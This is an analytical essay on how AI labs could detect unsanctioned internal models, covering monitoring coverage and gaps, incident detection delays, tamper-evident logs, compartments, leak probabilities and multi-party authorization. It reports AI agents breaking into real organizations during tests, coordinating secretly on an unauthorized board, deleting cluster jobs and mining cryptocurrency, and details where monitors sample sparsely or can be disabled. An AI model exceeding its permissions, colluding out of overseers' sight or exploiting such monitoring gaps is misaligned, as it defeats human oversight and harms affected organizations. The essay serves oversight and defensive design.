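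Few people at a lab have the job of reading alerts. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) uses public documents to model how a typical frontier lab controls its internal AI agents. The model has six human roles. A small audit team reads the cases that software passes to it, and incident responders investigate the serious ones. The others are code reviewers, people who approve an agent's unusual commands, an executive responsible for safety, and any employee who reports something worrying. Actual labs may divide the work differently.

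### How much people read

The published figures cover only monitoring of the AI agents that staff use in their work. Carlucci and colleagues report that OpenAI monitors about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, with a 30-minute review delay. OpenAI has said that the unmonitored traffic comes mainly from custom or local setups.

Over five months, the system checked tens of millions of coding sessions and raised about 1,000 moderate alerts, according to IT Brief UK. That is about 46 alerts a week, or at most one per 10,000 sessions. Many came from OpenAI's deliberate tests, and no real session triggered the most serious alert level. OpenAI's Safety Oversight team and its Security Incident Response and Investigation team reviewed the alerts.

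Half an hour is too slow to prevent some harm. Carlucci and colleagues point out that an agent's code may already be part of the company's software by the time the monitor's result arrives. For a secret deployment that runs for months, though, a 30-minute delay hardly matters compared with whether the deployment raises an alert at all and whether the person reading the alert understands it.

They also cite a developer whose staff review about thirty summaries a week. The developer is Anthropic, which gives the figure in its April 2026 risk update on Claude Mythos Preview. One of its monitors flags about 1% of the exchanges it reads, and a second stage of software discards 95% of those flags. Of 100,000 exchanges, 1,000 would therefore be flagged and 50 would remain. The software then summarizes the most worrying cases for researchers, who read on the order of 50 full sessions a week, or roughly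 one for every hundred employees.

Anthropic tested the second stage by adding five transcripts of staged misconduct to a day's traffic, and the software forwarded four of them. The test was small, and the software also missed two real incidents in which Mythos Preview accidentally deleted large numbers of jobs on a cluster. The monitor flagged both, but neither reached a researcher through this system, probably because the second stage looks for more dangerous kinds of misconduct.

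Coverage also varies widely by type of traffic. This monitor checks a 25% sample of exchanges in which the most common agent tools take an action, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic that shows signs of tool use. If the sampling is random, the chance that it checks at least one of *n* suspicious exchanges is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*, where *q* is the sampling rate. For ten exchanges, the chance is 94% at the 25% rate and 2% at the 0.2% rate. A simpler monitor, which checks only the model's output, covers more of the traffic.

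Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk in August, mainly because of cybersecurity incidents. All of them happened in the traffic with the low 0.2% rate, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the security blog rud.is's account of the company's 186-page report.

Monitoring every agent could still miss secret projects. These monitors are designed to detect models that misbehave, so an agent that does exactly what its user asks may raise no alert, even if nobody approved the user's project.

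Anthropic considers the risk of an unauthorized internal deployment, though it has in mind a model deploying itself. It rates both its monitoring and its company-wide checks on compute use as weak protection against this. It also doesn't claim that its security for model weights would stop "sophisticated insiders", whom it defines as people who have lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. That definition probably includes most of the staff who could make a private variant or run a model secretly.

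### How long it took to notice in 2026

Several incidents in 2026 show how long it took a lab to understand what had happened. From 11 to 13 July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a cybersecurity test. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, on 20 July, OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

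In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board. About 700 joined the attack. METR could count the messages afterwards, so records survived, but apparently no employee understood them in time. At one message a minute, one person would need about 29 working weeks to read them all.

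OpenAI published its findings on 21 July, which led Anthropic to search its own test records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the real systems of three organizations. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) explains that the models were doing exercises against fictional targets, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left the test environment connected to the internet.

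The earliest incident happened in April and went undetected for roughly three months, according to a letter to Anthropic from US Rep. Casar's office. The letter says that Anthropic began its review on 23 July and argues that nothing in the company's response suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's count of six bad runs among the 141,006 it reviewed. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had about a 4% chance of including any of the six.

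Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but generally used software to review only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Once staff had a specific reason to search the whole set, they found the incidents and published an account within a week. Anyone with access to the transcripts could have found the incidents at any time since April.

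The victims were not a reliable source of warning either. Two of the three organizations had not detected the intrusions before Anthropic contacted them, according to CyberScoop. The Record's *Anthropic says its AI hacked real-world companies in three incidents* reports that the affected organizations had not detected the activity and that Anthropic had yet to reach one of them.

OpenAI's delay was reportedly longer in a case involving a portal for Medicare, the US government's health insurance programme for older people. An OpenAI agent gained access in June, the company discovered this in August, and it notified the government in September. California's SB 53 requires companies to report serious incidents within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if the danger is imminent, so a company that takes two months to notice an incident hasn't missed the deadline.

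Another Anthropic incident involved people using a model without permission, so it is closer to case C. In April, contractors at outside data-labelling companies obtained a key to several models, including Mythos Preview, which they could access for about two weeks. rud.is reports that Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, so nearly all of those two weeks passed before the company knew about it.

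The incidents with agents are only indirect evidence about secret models. The companies had approved the tests, and the staff who ran them had no reason to delete records or invent explanations for analysts. A project that employees deliberately hide could take longer to discover. But a training run or deployment that lasts for weeks uses chips that other teams want, and the people who work on it may talk. The incidents are also weak evidence of how many accomplices a secret model needs, because apparently no employees knew about the break-ins for a time.

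Anthropic has since added software that blocks an agent's attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. It has also extended its offline monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents. These changes should shorten the delay in detecting the kind of incident that prompted them. They do less about an employee who runs an agent for an unapproved purpose, because that agent doesn't have to escape from anything.

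### Who notices first

Security staff sometimes notice a problem in training before the people doing the training. *Let It Flow* (2025), Alibaba's report on an AI agent called ROME, describes such a case. Early one morning, the company's cloud firewall flagged a burst of suspicious traffic from the training servers. Some of it looked like attempts to reach internal systems and some looked like cryptocurrency mining.

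The team first treated this as an ordinary security problem, such as a badly configured network or a break-in from outside. But the alerts kept recurring across several training runs. The team then compared the times of the alerts with the training records and found that the traffic coincided with moments when the agent was using tools and running code without being asked to.

The alert was severe and people read it quickly, but they misunderstood its cause until they compared the firewall's records with the training team's. If the two groups had not shared their records, the security staff might have spent weeks looking for an outside attacker. An analyst investigating strange activity from a secret model would be in a similar position without access to the list of approved projects.

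ByteDance confirmed in October 2024 that an intern on its commercial technology team, whom it had dismissed in August, had maliciously interfered with the training of models in one of the team's research projects. The company denied that this had affected its commercial products or its main large language model, and said that rumours of losses above ten million dollars on more than 8,000 chips were greatly exaggerated.

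ByteDance didn't explain in its statement who had noticed the interference or how long it had gone on. Colleagues whose training jobs fail are usually the first to suffer from sabotage, but they also have more innocent explanations for a failure than anyone else. ByteDance's training jobs stop and restart so often that one more failure would not make anyone suspect a colleague.

Sabotage is in one respect easier to notice than a secret training run, because it spoils work that somebody cares about. If a secret run doesn't interfere with other people's work, they don't have that reason to investigate.

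### Who can switch monitoring off

Staff need to be able to change a monitoring system so that they can correct bad rules, silence alerts during maintenance and make exceptions for unusual work. Anthropic acknowledges that its offline monitoring can be disabled in some simple ways, and withholds the details from the public version of its update.

Anthropic's longest known gap came from a setting. The company has filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone make biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that these filters did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 until April 2026. The roughly 50,000 contractors, vetted only by outside vendors, were giving feedback on the models' answers.

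According to rud.is, the setting that disabled the filters also stopped the system from logging what they would have flagged. There were no alerts to review for eleven months, and a system without alerts can look safe. Anthropic could check for misuse later only because it still had transcripts. It used another model to check them, which flagged 62 conversations, excluding deliberate safety tests, and the company found no evidence of worrying misuse.

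A monitoring gap can also matter when it affects only one employee. rud.is describes an Anthropic employee whose AI use the company didn't log or include in its automated offline monitoring. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. The deletion alerted staff to the incident. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. The company now has controls that would very likely have prevented the incident, although its offline monitoring still doesn't cover every employee or all use of sensitive clusters.

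This employee wasn't hiding a secret project. But an observer who didn't know about the exemption could easily have assumed that security staff were watching the agents, and would then have had little reason to report them.

Public documents rarely make clear who has the power to create such exceptions. Carlucci and colleagues found that labs describe their access controls and sandboxes (the restricted environments in which agents run) but don't identify who writes the policies behind them. The documents name an executive who can authorize temporary internal use of a model before a full audit, but nobody with the matching power to restrict a model's use. Labs may well have assigned these responsibilities without publishing them.

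Monitoring can also weaken without anyone deciding to turn it off. Carlucci and colleagues describe how exceptions accumulate, staff remove rules that never catch anything, and the number of cases grows faster than the number of reviewers. Each change is reasonable by itself. They inferred this from published descriptions and had no internal data to check whether it happens.

Anthropic reports something similar in its checks on training tasks. By spring 2026 it was producing tasks faster than its systems could vet them. Human reviewers also sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so flawed tasks stayed in training.

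A person who wants to hide a model has some of the same advantages as any other insider. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) lists legitimate access, knowledge of the organization and its security, and sometimes authority over others. At a lab, the people who maintain the monitoring have the most relevant knowledge, while executives have the most authority. A chief executive can order an exemption from monitoring but probably can't set it up alone, so the request brings in at least one member of the security staff. That person might be misled into helping, but their job is to be suspicious of unusual requests.

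### What tamper-evident logs change

A tamper-evident log uses a hash function to expose changes. The function turns any data into a short string of characters that serves as a fingerprint, and even a small change to the data produces a completely different fingerprint.

In the simplest design, each fingerprint depends on the new entry and the previous fingerprint: *h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁, *e*ₙ), where *h*ₙ is the fingerprint of the *n*th entry, *e*ₙ, and *H* is the hash function. If someone deletes entry 5,000 from a log of 9,000 entries, the fingerprints no longer match from that point on, and anyone who recalculates them can find where the problem starts.

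An administrator who can edit the log could recalculate the later fingerprints too, so someone outside the administrator's control has to keep a copy of the fingerprints. If an auditor receives the latest fingerprint every night, any later change to the entries it covers will produce a mismatch. The fingerprint reveals practically nothing about the entries, so a company could send it to an outsider without sharing trade secrets.

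Even unread logs can be useful later if nobody has altered them. Anthropic logs everything its models do during reinforcement learning and most of what they do in evaluations. It says this makes later investigations possible "absent tampering". A tamper-evident log would let investigators check for tampering rather than trust the people who maintain the records.

But the method can't recover an event that the system never recorded, so it would not have restored the missing flags from the contractors' conversations. If the company logged its settings, the method could have preserved a record that the filters were off, and an auditor might have asked why. Monitors can also write a regular entry to confirm that they are running, so that staff can notice within minutes when the entries stop.

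A tamper-evident log can still contain false labels. If an engineer records an unsanctioned run as part of an approved project, the log will preserve the false entry along with the engineer's name and the date, which may help an investigator a year later.

A tamper-evident log affects how many people must know mainly by limiting what its administrator can hide. With an ordinary log, one administrator who is in on the secret can delete evidence that forty other people might have found. Deleting it from a tamper-evident log leaves a mismatch that the auditor can find, so the secret also depends on the auditor's silence or carelessness. If the administrator deletes nothing, the evidence remains for anyone who checks the log later.

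How long the evidence lasts depends on how long the company keeps its records. Anthropic found its April incidents because it still had the transcripts in late July. If it had deleted them after 30 days, the review would have begun about two months after they were gone.

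## Compartments, cover stories and leaks

Anyone who knows about a secret model can tell a colleague, a regulator or a journalist at any time, whereas logs expose the model only if someone checks them. Compartments reduce the number of people who know. Companies mostly use them to protect legitimate projects, but routine secrecy also makes an unapproved project harder to recognize.

### What a compartment changes

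Suppose 20 engineers are building a model without the board's required approval. In an open company, they talk about it at lunch, colleagues ask why it isn't on the list of projects, and someone soon finds out that the board has never heard of it. If the project's leader puts the same work in a compartment, colleagues outside it learn at most that a confidential project exists. The engineers inside know what they are building, but most have only the leader's word that the board approved it.

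Because of the compartment, some people who might have knowingly taken part are misled into helping, and colleagues who might have noticed the project know nothing about it. The compartment also makes it harder to check a cover story, which is a false account of what a project is for or who approved it. An engineer with doubts would normally ask someone on another team, but the compartment's rules forbid that.

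Secrecy around a project wouldn't look strange at a company with many legitimate secrets. A code name and a manager who won't discuss her team's project will make people curious at a company with no other confidential work, but at a frontier lab they probably mean that a new model is coming. If Kokotajlo is right that labs will develop their best systems in small internal silos, staff will see even more projects they aren't allowed to ask about.

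### Compartments at AI companies

The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had restricted access to sensitive information and was vetting staff more closely. OpenAI sped up these changes after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model that January, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025). Employees could work only on projects they had specific clearance for, a practice that The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* calls "information tenting".

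The best-known example is OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, developed under the code name Strawberry. Only staff cleared for the project could discuss it in shared office space, according to Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*. Some employees found the rules almost unworkable, and one told the Financial Times, "You either had everything or nothing." OpenAI has since refined the approach.

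An all-or-nothing access rule could help or hurt someone hiding a model. Everyone inside the compartment sees all the technical work, so more of them can notice that something is wrong. But they see only the technical work, which doesn't show whether the board approved the model.

Anthropic divided its secrets more finely. In 2023 Dario Amodei told the Dwarkesh Podcast that the company limited knowledge of each "compute multiplier", a design change that makes training more efficient, to the people who needed it. Very few people could therefore leak all of these secrets, though more could leak one. But if few researchers see the whole research programme, few can tell when a project doesn't belong in it.

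Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) describes such rules in much more detail. Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, wanted to keep discoveries that could speed up AI from spreading. Each secret project had a written list of the people who knew about it. Those people could tell colleagues only that they were working on something secret. Ideally, employees who didn't need to know wouldn't even know how many secret projects there were. Staff were to share information aloud rather than in writing when possible, which also leaves fewer records for an investigator.

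Under Conjecture's policy, any employee could ask to start a secret project, and the default was to accept. As a safeguard, the infohazard coordinator had to be on every project's list, so an engineer who doubted that a project was genuine could ask the coordinator about it without breaking the rules. But the coordinator was the chief executive, Connor Leahy, so the safeguard wouldn't have worked against him. A frontier lab would need a second person on every list who answers to the board.

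In *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that labs had almost no compartments. He wrote that thousands of people across the labs had access to the most important secrets, though probably only dozens at a given lab needed to know the key details of any one breakthrough.

Little is publicly known about how far this has changed by 2026. Redwood Research, writing after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, describes only "some compartmentalization". It guesses that a well-connected outside researcher who joined a lab as a technical employee would close more than half of the information gap with the chief executive. If so, technical staff still hear a lot about approved projects, and someone hiding a model from them would have to keep it more secret than most approved projects.

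### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people to build the first atomic bombs, and most of them didn't know what they were making. At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, operators watched gauges and turned dials on machines that separated uranium, and many learned what the uranium was for only after the United States bombed Hiroshima in August 1945.

The Manhattan Project shows that compartments can work on a very large scale, but it is a poor model for an unsanctioned project. The government had approved it, so a worker who discovered its purpose had no wrongdoing to report. The country was also at war, and the army guarded the sites. Even so, some of those who knew the most leaked secrets, including Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who passed details of the bomb's design to the Soviet Union.

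An AI lab also couldn't keep its workers as ignorant, because anyone who operates a training run knows they are training a model. A compartment can hide only who will use the model and whether anyone approved it.

### The arithmetic of leaks

Suppose *N* people know a secret, and each independently has a probability *p* of disclosing it in a given year. The probability that all of them stay quiet that year is (1 − *p*)^*N*, so the probability of a leak is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

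At *p* = 2%, the risk of a leak within a year is about 10% for 5 people, 64% for 50, and nearly 100% for 500. Over *t* years, the exponent becomes *N* × *t*, so five people keeping a secret for ten years run the same 64% risk as 50 people keeping it for one.

The 2% is an assumption, and nobody has measured *p* at an AI company. Conjecture did a similar calculation for a staff of 30. If each person has a 99% chance of keeping all of the company's secrets, the chance that all 30 do is 74%. It falls to 21% if each person's chance is 95%, and to 4% if it is 90%.

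Amodei remarked in the podcast interview that a company of 1,000 people in which everyone knows every secret is guaranteed to have a leaker. He wasn't giving an estimate, but if "guaranteed" means a 99% chance within a year, *p* has to be only about 0.5%.

### Grimes's estimate

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, estimated *p* from three secrets that came out. His formula for the probability *L* that a secret leaks within *t* years is:

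*L* = 1 − exp(−*t* × [1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*])

The part in square brackets is the simple formula for one year. Grimes treats it as the average number of leaks per year and assumes that leaks happen at random at that rate. His formula gives almost the same answer as the simple one when the risk is small. When the risk is large, it gives a lower answer, because the average can never exceed one leak per year. Even if a million people know a secret, his formula gives at most a 63% chance of a leak in the first year.

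To estimate *p*, Grimes assumed that each secret had at least a 50% chance of having leaked by the time it did. He then needed the number of people involved and how long the secret had lasted:

- **PRISM**, the internet surveillance programme at the US National Security Agency that Edward Snowden exposed in 2013: 30,000 people and six years, which gives a *p* of about 4 in a million per year.
- **The Tuskegee study**, in which the US Public Health Service withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis: 6,700 people and 25 years, which also gives about 4 in a million.
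- **The FBI laboratory**, where Frederic Whitehurst exposed unsound forensic tests: 500 people and six years, which gives about 245 in a million.

These are minimum values because Grimes used total staff numbers, even though far fewer people would have known each secret. He did this to show that huge supposed hoaxes, such as a faked Moon landing, would fail even under assumptions that favoured the conspirators. In the terms used for secret models, his counts include potential finders and people who knew nothing.

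The estimate of *p* depends heavily on the assumed size of the group. Grimes notes that 28 FBI agents worked on the discredited hair analysis. If only those 28 had known about the problems, the same method would give a *p* of about 0.44% per year, 18 times his figure for the laboratory. A group of 28 is too small for the whole scandal, since Whitehurst exposed problems well beyond hair analysis, but 500 is probably too large.

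The table uses the simple formula to show the chance of a leak within a year.

| Basis for *p* | *p* per year | 5 people | 50 people | 500 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, all 30,000 staff | 0.0004% | 0.002% | 0.02% | 0.2% |
| FBI laboratory, 500 staff | 0.025% | 0.1% | 1.2% | 12% |
| FBI, 28 hair analysts only | 0.44% | 2% | 20% | 89% |
| Assumed | 2% | 10% | 64% | Nearly 100% |

For 50 people, the chance of a leak ranges from 0.02% to 64%. Using the PRISM figure, Grimes calculates that about 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years with at most a 5% risk of exposure. With his figure for the FBI laboratory, the limit would be about 42 people. His study therefore supports his conclusion about enormous hoaxes much better than it supports any particular number for a secret project at an AI lab.

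Grimes's *Correction* (2016) fixed the formula for groups whose size changes over time. In the original version, the probability that a secret had already leaked could fall as conspirators died, which is impossible. His results for groups of constant size didn't change. The corrected version is useful for labs because former employees still remember what they worked on. If a team of ten replaces two members a year, about 16 people know its secret after three years. At *p* = 2%, counting the former members raises the three-year risk under the simple formula from about 45% to 55%.

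### Problems with a single probability

All three of Grimes's secrets came out, so his sample leaves out secrets that are still hidden, and including them would lower *p*. Grimes acknowledges this but thinks his inflated staff numbers more than make up for it. Nobody can check this, because nobody has a list of the secrets that lasted. Aschenbrenner says employees of quantitative trading firms have told him they could destroy their firm's advantage with an hour's conversation, yet the firms keep that advantage. This is hearsay, but it suggests that *p* can be low where people have a lot to lose.

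People's decisions to speak also depend on each other, because members of a team often share the same view of their leader. Suppose that in half of all 50-person teams nobody would ever talk, and in the other half each person has a 4% chance of talking each year. The average is still 2% per person, but the chance that a randomly chosen team leaks within a year is about 43%, compared with 64% if everyone independently had a 2% chance of talking. A group that shares one loyalty is therefore safer for its leader than the formula implies.

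Loyalty and fear also vary between individuals, and the leader of a secret project can choose whom to tell. Five old friends might each have a *p* of 0.2%, which makes a leak within a year only 1% likely. If one of them falls out with the leader and his *p* rises to 30%, the chance of a leak rises to about 31%, almost all of it due to him.

What counts as a leak depends on who the secret is being kept from. Whitehurst wrote several hundred letters to his superiors between 1992 and 1997, and they ignored him. A letter like his would be much more likely to expose a secret model if an engineer were hiding it from management than if the chief executive were hiding it. So *p* should be higher for the engineer's secret, even if exactly the same people know.

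### People who don't know they have a secret

The formula counts only people who know they have something to disclose. An observer who sees a large job on the cluster but suspects nothing has nothing to report, so 500 such observers don't increase *N*. A misled helper doesn't count either until she learns the truth.

But misled helpers can learn the truth, and one who does is probably more likely to report it than someone who agreed to take part. Let *K* be the number of knowing participants and *M* the number of people who have been misled. Each misled person has a yearly chance *q* of finding out and then a chance *r* of reporting it. The chance of exposure within a year is roughly:

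1 − (1 − *p*)^*K* × (1 − *qr*)^*M*

The earlier crew of 15 has two knowing participants and 13 people who believe the project is official. If *p* is 2%, *q* is 5% and *r* is 50%, the two who know create a 4% risk of exposure, and including the other 13 raises the total risk to 31%. If a strict compartment cuts *q* to 1%, the total risk falls to 10%.

These numbers are invented, but they show how the usual approach of counting the people in on a secret can miss most of the danger to the person keeping it. A company can also change *q* more easily than anyone's loyalty. It could raise *q* by letting any employee confirm that a confidential project has approval, without telling them what the project is.

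### Contracts and shares

AI companies' contracts discourage public leaks. In its January statement on raising concerns, OpenAI (2026) says current and former employees may not reveal trade secrets, except in disclosures the law protects. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) treats leaking to the media, bypassing access controls and using company resources for personal purposes as misconduct. Someone hiding a private variant of a model would therefore probably break the same policy as someone leaking to the media.

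OpenAI staff can report misconduct anonymously through a phone and web service called the Integrity Line. The company aims to acknowledge reports within two business days, and it checks for conflicts of interest before choosing an investigator. It warns that it may be unable to investigate very vague reports, so a report from someone who has only noticed that something seems odd may go no further.

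OpenAI handles reports about AI safety differently. One aim of the review, which OpenAI doesn't treat as a formal investigation, is to find out whether the right people made the decision. That would be especially useful to know about a secret model.

The risk of losing shares can also keep employees quiet. Until May 2024, OpenAI required departing staff to sign agreements not to criticize the company if they wanted to keep equity they had already earned, according to The Information. AIWI, a Berlin organization that supports AI whistleblowers, reports that OpenAI dropped the policy after it became public and released most former employees from these agreements. Anthropic also removed such terms from its standard agreements.

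Employees who still own shares have a financial reason to avoid a scandal. If the project is unsanctioned, this could lead them either to keep quiet or to report it, since a colleague's secret model also threatens the value of their shares.

Companies can also make leakers more likely to be caught. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* describes a system that searches internal documents, Slack messages and email for information that has appeared in a news article, then shows the security team who had access to that information. It isn't clear whether the system has caught anyone.

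Small compartments make this kind of tracing much easier. Almost any of 500 people who knew a leaked fact could have been the source, but if only five knew it, each is an obvious suspect, so *p* may fall as *N* falls. Anonymous reporting could offset this, but only if staff believe the company can't identify them.

### Legal protection

In June 2024, current and former OpenAI employees published an open letter asking AI companies to protect staff who raise safety concerns, according to The Star's *Former OpenAI employees lead push to protect whistleblowers flagging artificial intelligence risks* (2024). California's SB 53 now protects some employees who do this. It forbids frontier developers from using rules or contracts to stop a "covered employee" from making protected disclosures, and it bans retaliation.

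The definition of a covered employee is narrow. It includes people responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). An alignment auditor would probably qualify. Cluster operators, capacity planners and accountants are the most likely to notice a large secret run, but they might not be covered.

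The law also requires companies to give covered employees an anonymous way to report catastrophic risks or violations of SB 53, and to give those who report monthly updates on any investigation. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) explains that officers and directors must receive quarterly summaries of these reports, except for anyone implicated in them. If the system works as intended, the board could hear about a model that the chief executive is hiding. Employees can sue over retaliation, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

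A small secret deployment might not create a catastrophic risk or violate SB 53. An employee who reported it would then have to rely on other laws or the company's own rules for protection. OpenAI's policy prohibits retaliation against its workers, including contractors, and lets them report concerns to government agencies without telling the company first.

European Union law protects a wider group, including former employees, job applicants and suppliers. It protects disclosures to the press only in limited circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act in time or the danger is imminent. An engineer in Europe who took a suspicion straight to a journalist might therefore have no protection.

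When AIWI assessed OpenAI's 2026 policy, it noted that xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not published theirs. Employees can usually read an unpublished policy, but outside lawyers and researchers can't warn them about its weaknesses.

### Leaks about unreleased models

Outsiders often hear something about a model before its release, but usually not everything. By November 2023, press reports had revealed that OpenAI had a project called Q*. Redwood Research treats Q* as an early form of o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024, and says OpenAI kept o1 secret for ten months. The press reports and Redwood's claim can both be true, because the project's name became public while most of what the model could do stayed secret.

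GPT-4 seems to have been a better-kept secret. OpenAI finished pre-training it about seven months before release. In Redwood's post, a well-connected researcher writes that he would have liked to know then how much more intelligent it was. He also says that researchers at the labs occasionally tell him things that seem like leaks of important proprietary information, and he often hears gossip about one lab from friends at another. Aschenbrenner described similar talk at parties in San Francisco.

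This record can't provide a value for *p*, because nobody knows how many people knew each secret or how many other secrets never came out. It also concerns approved models, for which a leaked name does little damage because the company can still keep the technical details secret. A leaked name could expose an unsanctioned model if it reaches someone who knows which projects the company has approved.

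## How multi-party authorization changes the count

A leak can expose a secret model only after someone has started work on it. Multi-party authorization can stop the work earlier, because the software blocks certain actions until other people approve them. It also sets a minimum for how many people see each request. But approvers may believe a false account of the request, so several people can approve a secret project while only one person knows what it is.

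### From request to record

Suppose a researcher wants to copy a model's weights to her team's machines. Under multi-party authorization, the process would go roughly like this:

1. She submits a request that names the model, the machines and how long she needs access.
2. She states a purpose, such as preparing an evaluation.
3. The request goes to approvers from a pool of eligible colleagues. The company's policy sets how many of them must agree, a number usually written as *k*.
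4. Each approver reads the request and accepts or refuses it.
5. If *k* people accept, the software makes the copy or gives her temporary access. Otherwise it does nothing.
6. The software records who asked, who approved, when, and for what stated purpose.

Companies differ on who chooses the approvers in step 3. *Multi-party approval with JIT Access 1.2* (jpassing, 2023) describes a tool for Google's cloud service that finds everyone else eligible for the same access and lets the requester pick one of them as the approver. The request includes her justification and expires after some hours. A lab could use the same design but have the software pick the approver.

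Approvers also need to know exactly what step 5 will do. In *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter of Google's book on secure systems, Barrett, Joyner and colleagues argue that approvers can be much more confident when the action is small and specific. A request to copy one named file to one named machine is specific, unlike a request for eight hours of full access to the storage system, where the log may show only that the session took place.

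The software counts accounts rather than people. If all the approvers use the same kind of company computer, someone who breaks into one may be able to break into several. Barrett and colleagues suggest that requesters also confirm risky actions on a separate, better-protected phone. They add that this does nothing by itself against a dishonest employee, so a second person must still approve.

### Actions a lab could protect

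| Action | Secret models affected | What an approver would need to check |
|---|---|---|
| Copying weights | Private variants and secretly run copies | An approved project needs this model on these machines |
| Starting a large job | New frontier models | An approved project has a budget for a job of this size |
| Changing training data or its filters | Hidden changes to the main model | The new data went through review |
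| Promoting a model to general use | Hidden changes to the main model | The weights are identical to the version that evaluators tested |
| Changing access rules or the list of approvers | All four cases | The person who benefits isn't also approving the change |
| Switching off logs or monitoring | All four cases | Someone outside the team knows about the gap and when it will end |

*AI Integrity* recommends multi-party authorization for dataset changes, data filter updates and model releases. It also recommends an independent check that the deployed model matches the authorized version, because someone could train an altered model separately and swap it in after the approval. Comparing the fingerprints of the two sets of weights would reveal the swap. Such a check is much harder during training, because the weights change constantly and there is no fixed version to compare them with.

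The controls in the last two rows of the table protect the others. If one administrator can edit the list of approvers, every approval depends on that administrator's honesty. Snowflake's *Multi-party Approval* explains that every policy on its commercial data platform must include a rule requiring approval for changes to the approval system itself and to the login settings that determine who can sign in as an approver. Commvault's *Multi-Person Authorization to Minimize Insider Threat* describes a 24-hour wait before a new approver can take part. But most of Commvault's protected operations also allow a list of users who are exempt from approval, and a lab that kept such a list would need to watch it closely.

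A lab can't require approval for every training job. ByteDance ran 778,135 language-model training jobs in three months, or about 8,600 a day. If each job needed two one-minute approvals, they would take about 290 hours a day, or the full working day of 36 people. Those people would soon stop reading the requests. So a lab would probably require approval only for jobs above some size, which would cover a new frontier model but not a run of 10^22 FLOP.

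For a private variant or a secretly run copy, the main obstacle is therefore the approval required to copy the weights. This requirement works only if staff don't already have permanent access to the weights, as many researchers and engineers probably do. Replacing that access with temporary grants would change daily work more than adding an approval for large jobs.

### What an approver understands

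An approver who reads a request knows that something is happening but may not know whether the stated purpose is true. Carlucci and colleagues describe a related problem in code review. When an AI agent submits code with an explanation, the reviewer reads the explanation before or alongside the code and tends to confirm the stated intent instead of judging the code independently. They argue that this happens even to careful reviewers with plenty of time, though they didn't observe any reviewers at work. A human colleague's explanation could easily have the same effect.

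Approvers may also understand a request and still feel unable to refuse it. Barrett and colleagues describe an engineer who doubts a request but won't reject it because it comes from a manager, or from someone standing over the desk. They suggest letting approvers refer a request to a security team afterwards, or having someone independent audit a share of all approvals. They advise building the system only after making sure that people can say no, since it otherwise has little value.

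The stated purpose is easier to check if it refers to another record. Google attaches "structured justifications", such as the number of a bug report or customer case, to sensitive actions. If a support worker opens a customer's payment details, software can check that the case belongs to that customer. A lab could use the project numbers suggested earlier for training jobs in the same way. Software could check that the requester works on the project and that the project needs the model.

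This would stop an invented project but not a real one used as cover. Someone who works on an approved evaluation could request the weights for it and then use them for something else. To catch that, a reviewer would have to use compute accounting to compare the request with what the machines did afterwards. The approval record makes this easier because it contains a specific claim to check.

### Random approvers and chosen approvers

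Suppose each eligible approver independently has a 2% chance of being willing to knowingly approve a secret model. If the software picks two approvers at random, the chance that both are willing is 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04%. If one approval is enough and the initiator can choose from 20 people, the chance that at least one of them is willing is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33%.

Those two figures differ in both the number of approvers and the way they are chosen. The table separates the effects.

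| Approvals needed | Software picks at random | Initiator chooses from 20 people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 33% |
| 2 | 0.04% | 6% |
| 3 | 0.0008% | 0.7% |

If the requester can choose the approvers, even three approvals protect only slightly better than one approval from someone picked at random from a pool in which 1% are willing to approve the request. Letting the requester choose therefore removes most of the benefit of adding approvers.

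The right-hand column assumes that the initiator knows who would say yes, perhaps because they are old friends. An initiator who has to ask runs a large risk of being reported each time. If half of those who refuse also report the approach, the chance of finding one willing person before anyone reports it falls from 33% to about 4%. The pool protects the company partly because its members might report an approach, so a reporting channel is worth having alongside the approval software.

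The 2% is invented, like the earlier values for leaks. It also matters less than the chance that an honest approver believes a false purpose. Call the chance of knowing collusion *c* and the chance that an honest approver is misled *m*. A random approver then accepts the request with probability:

*c* + (1 − *c*) × *m*

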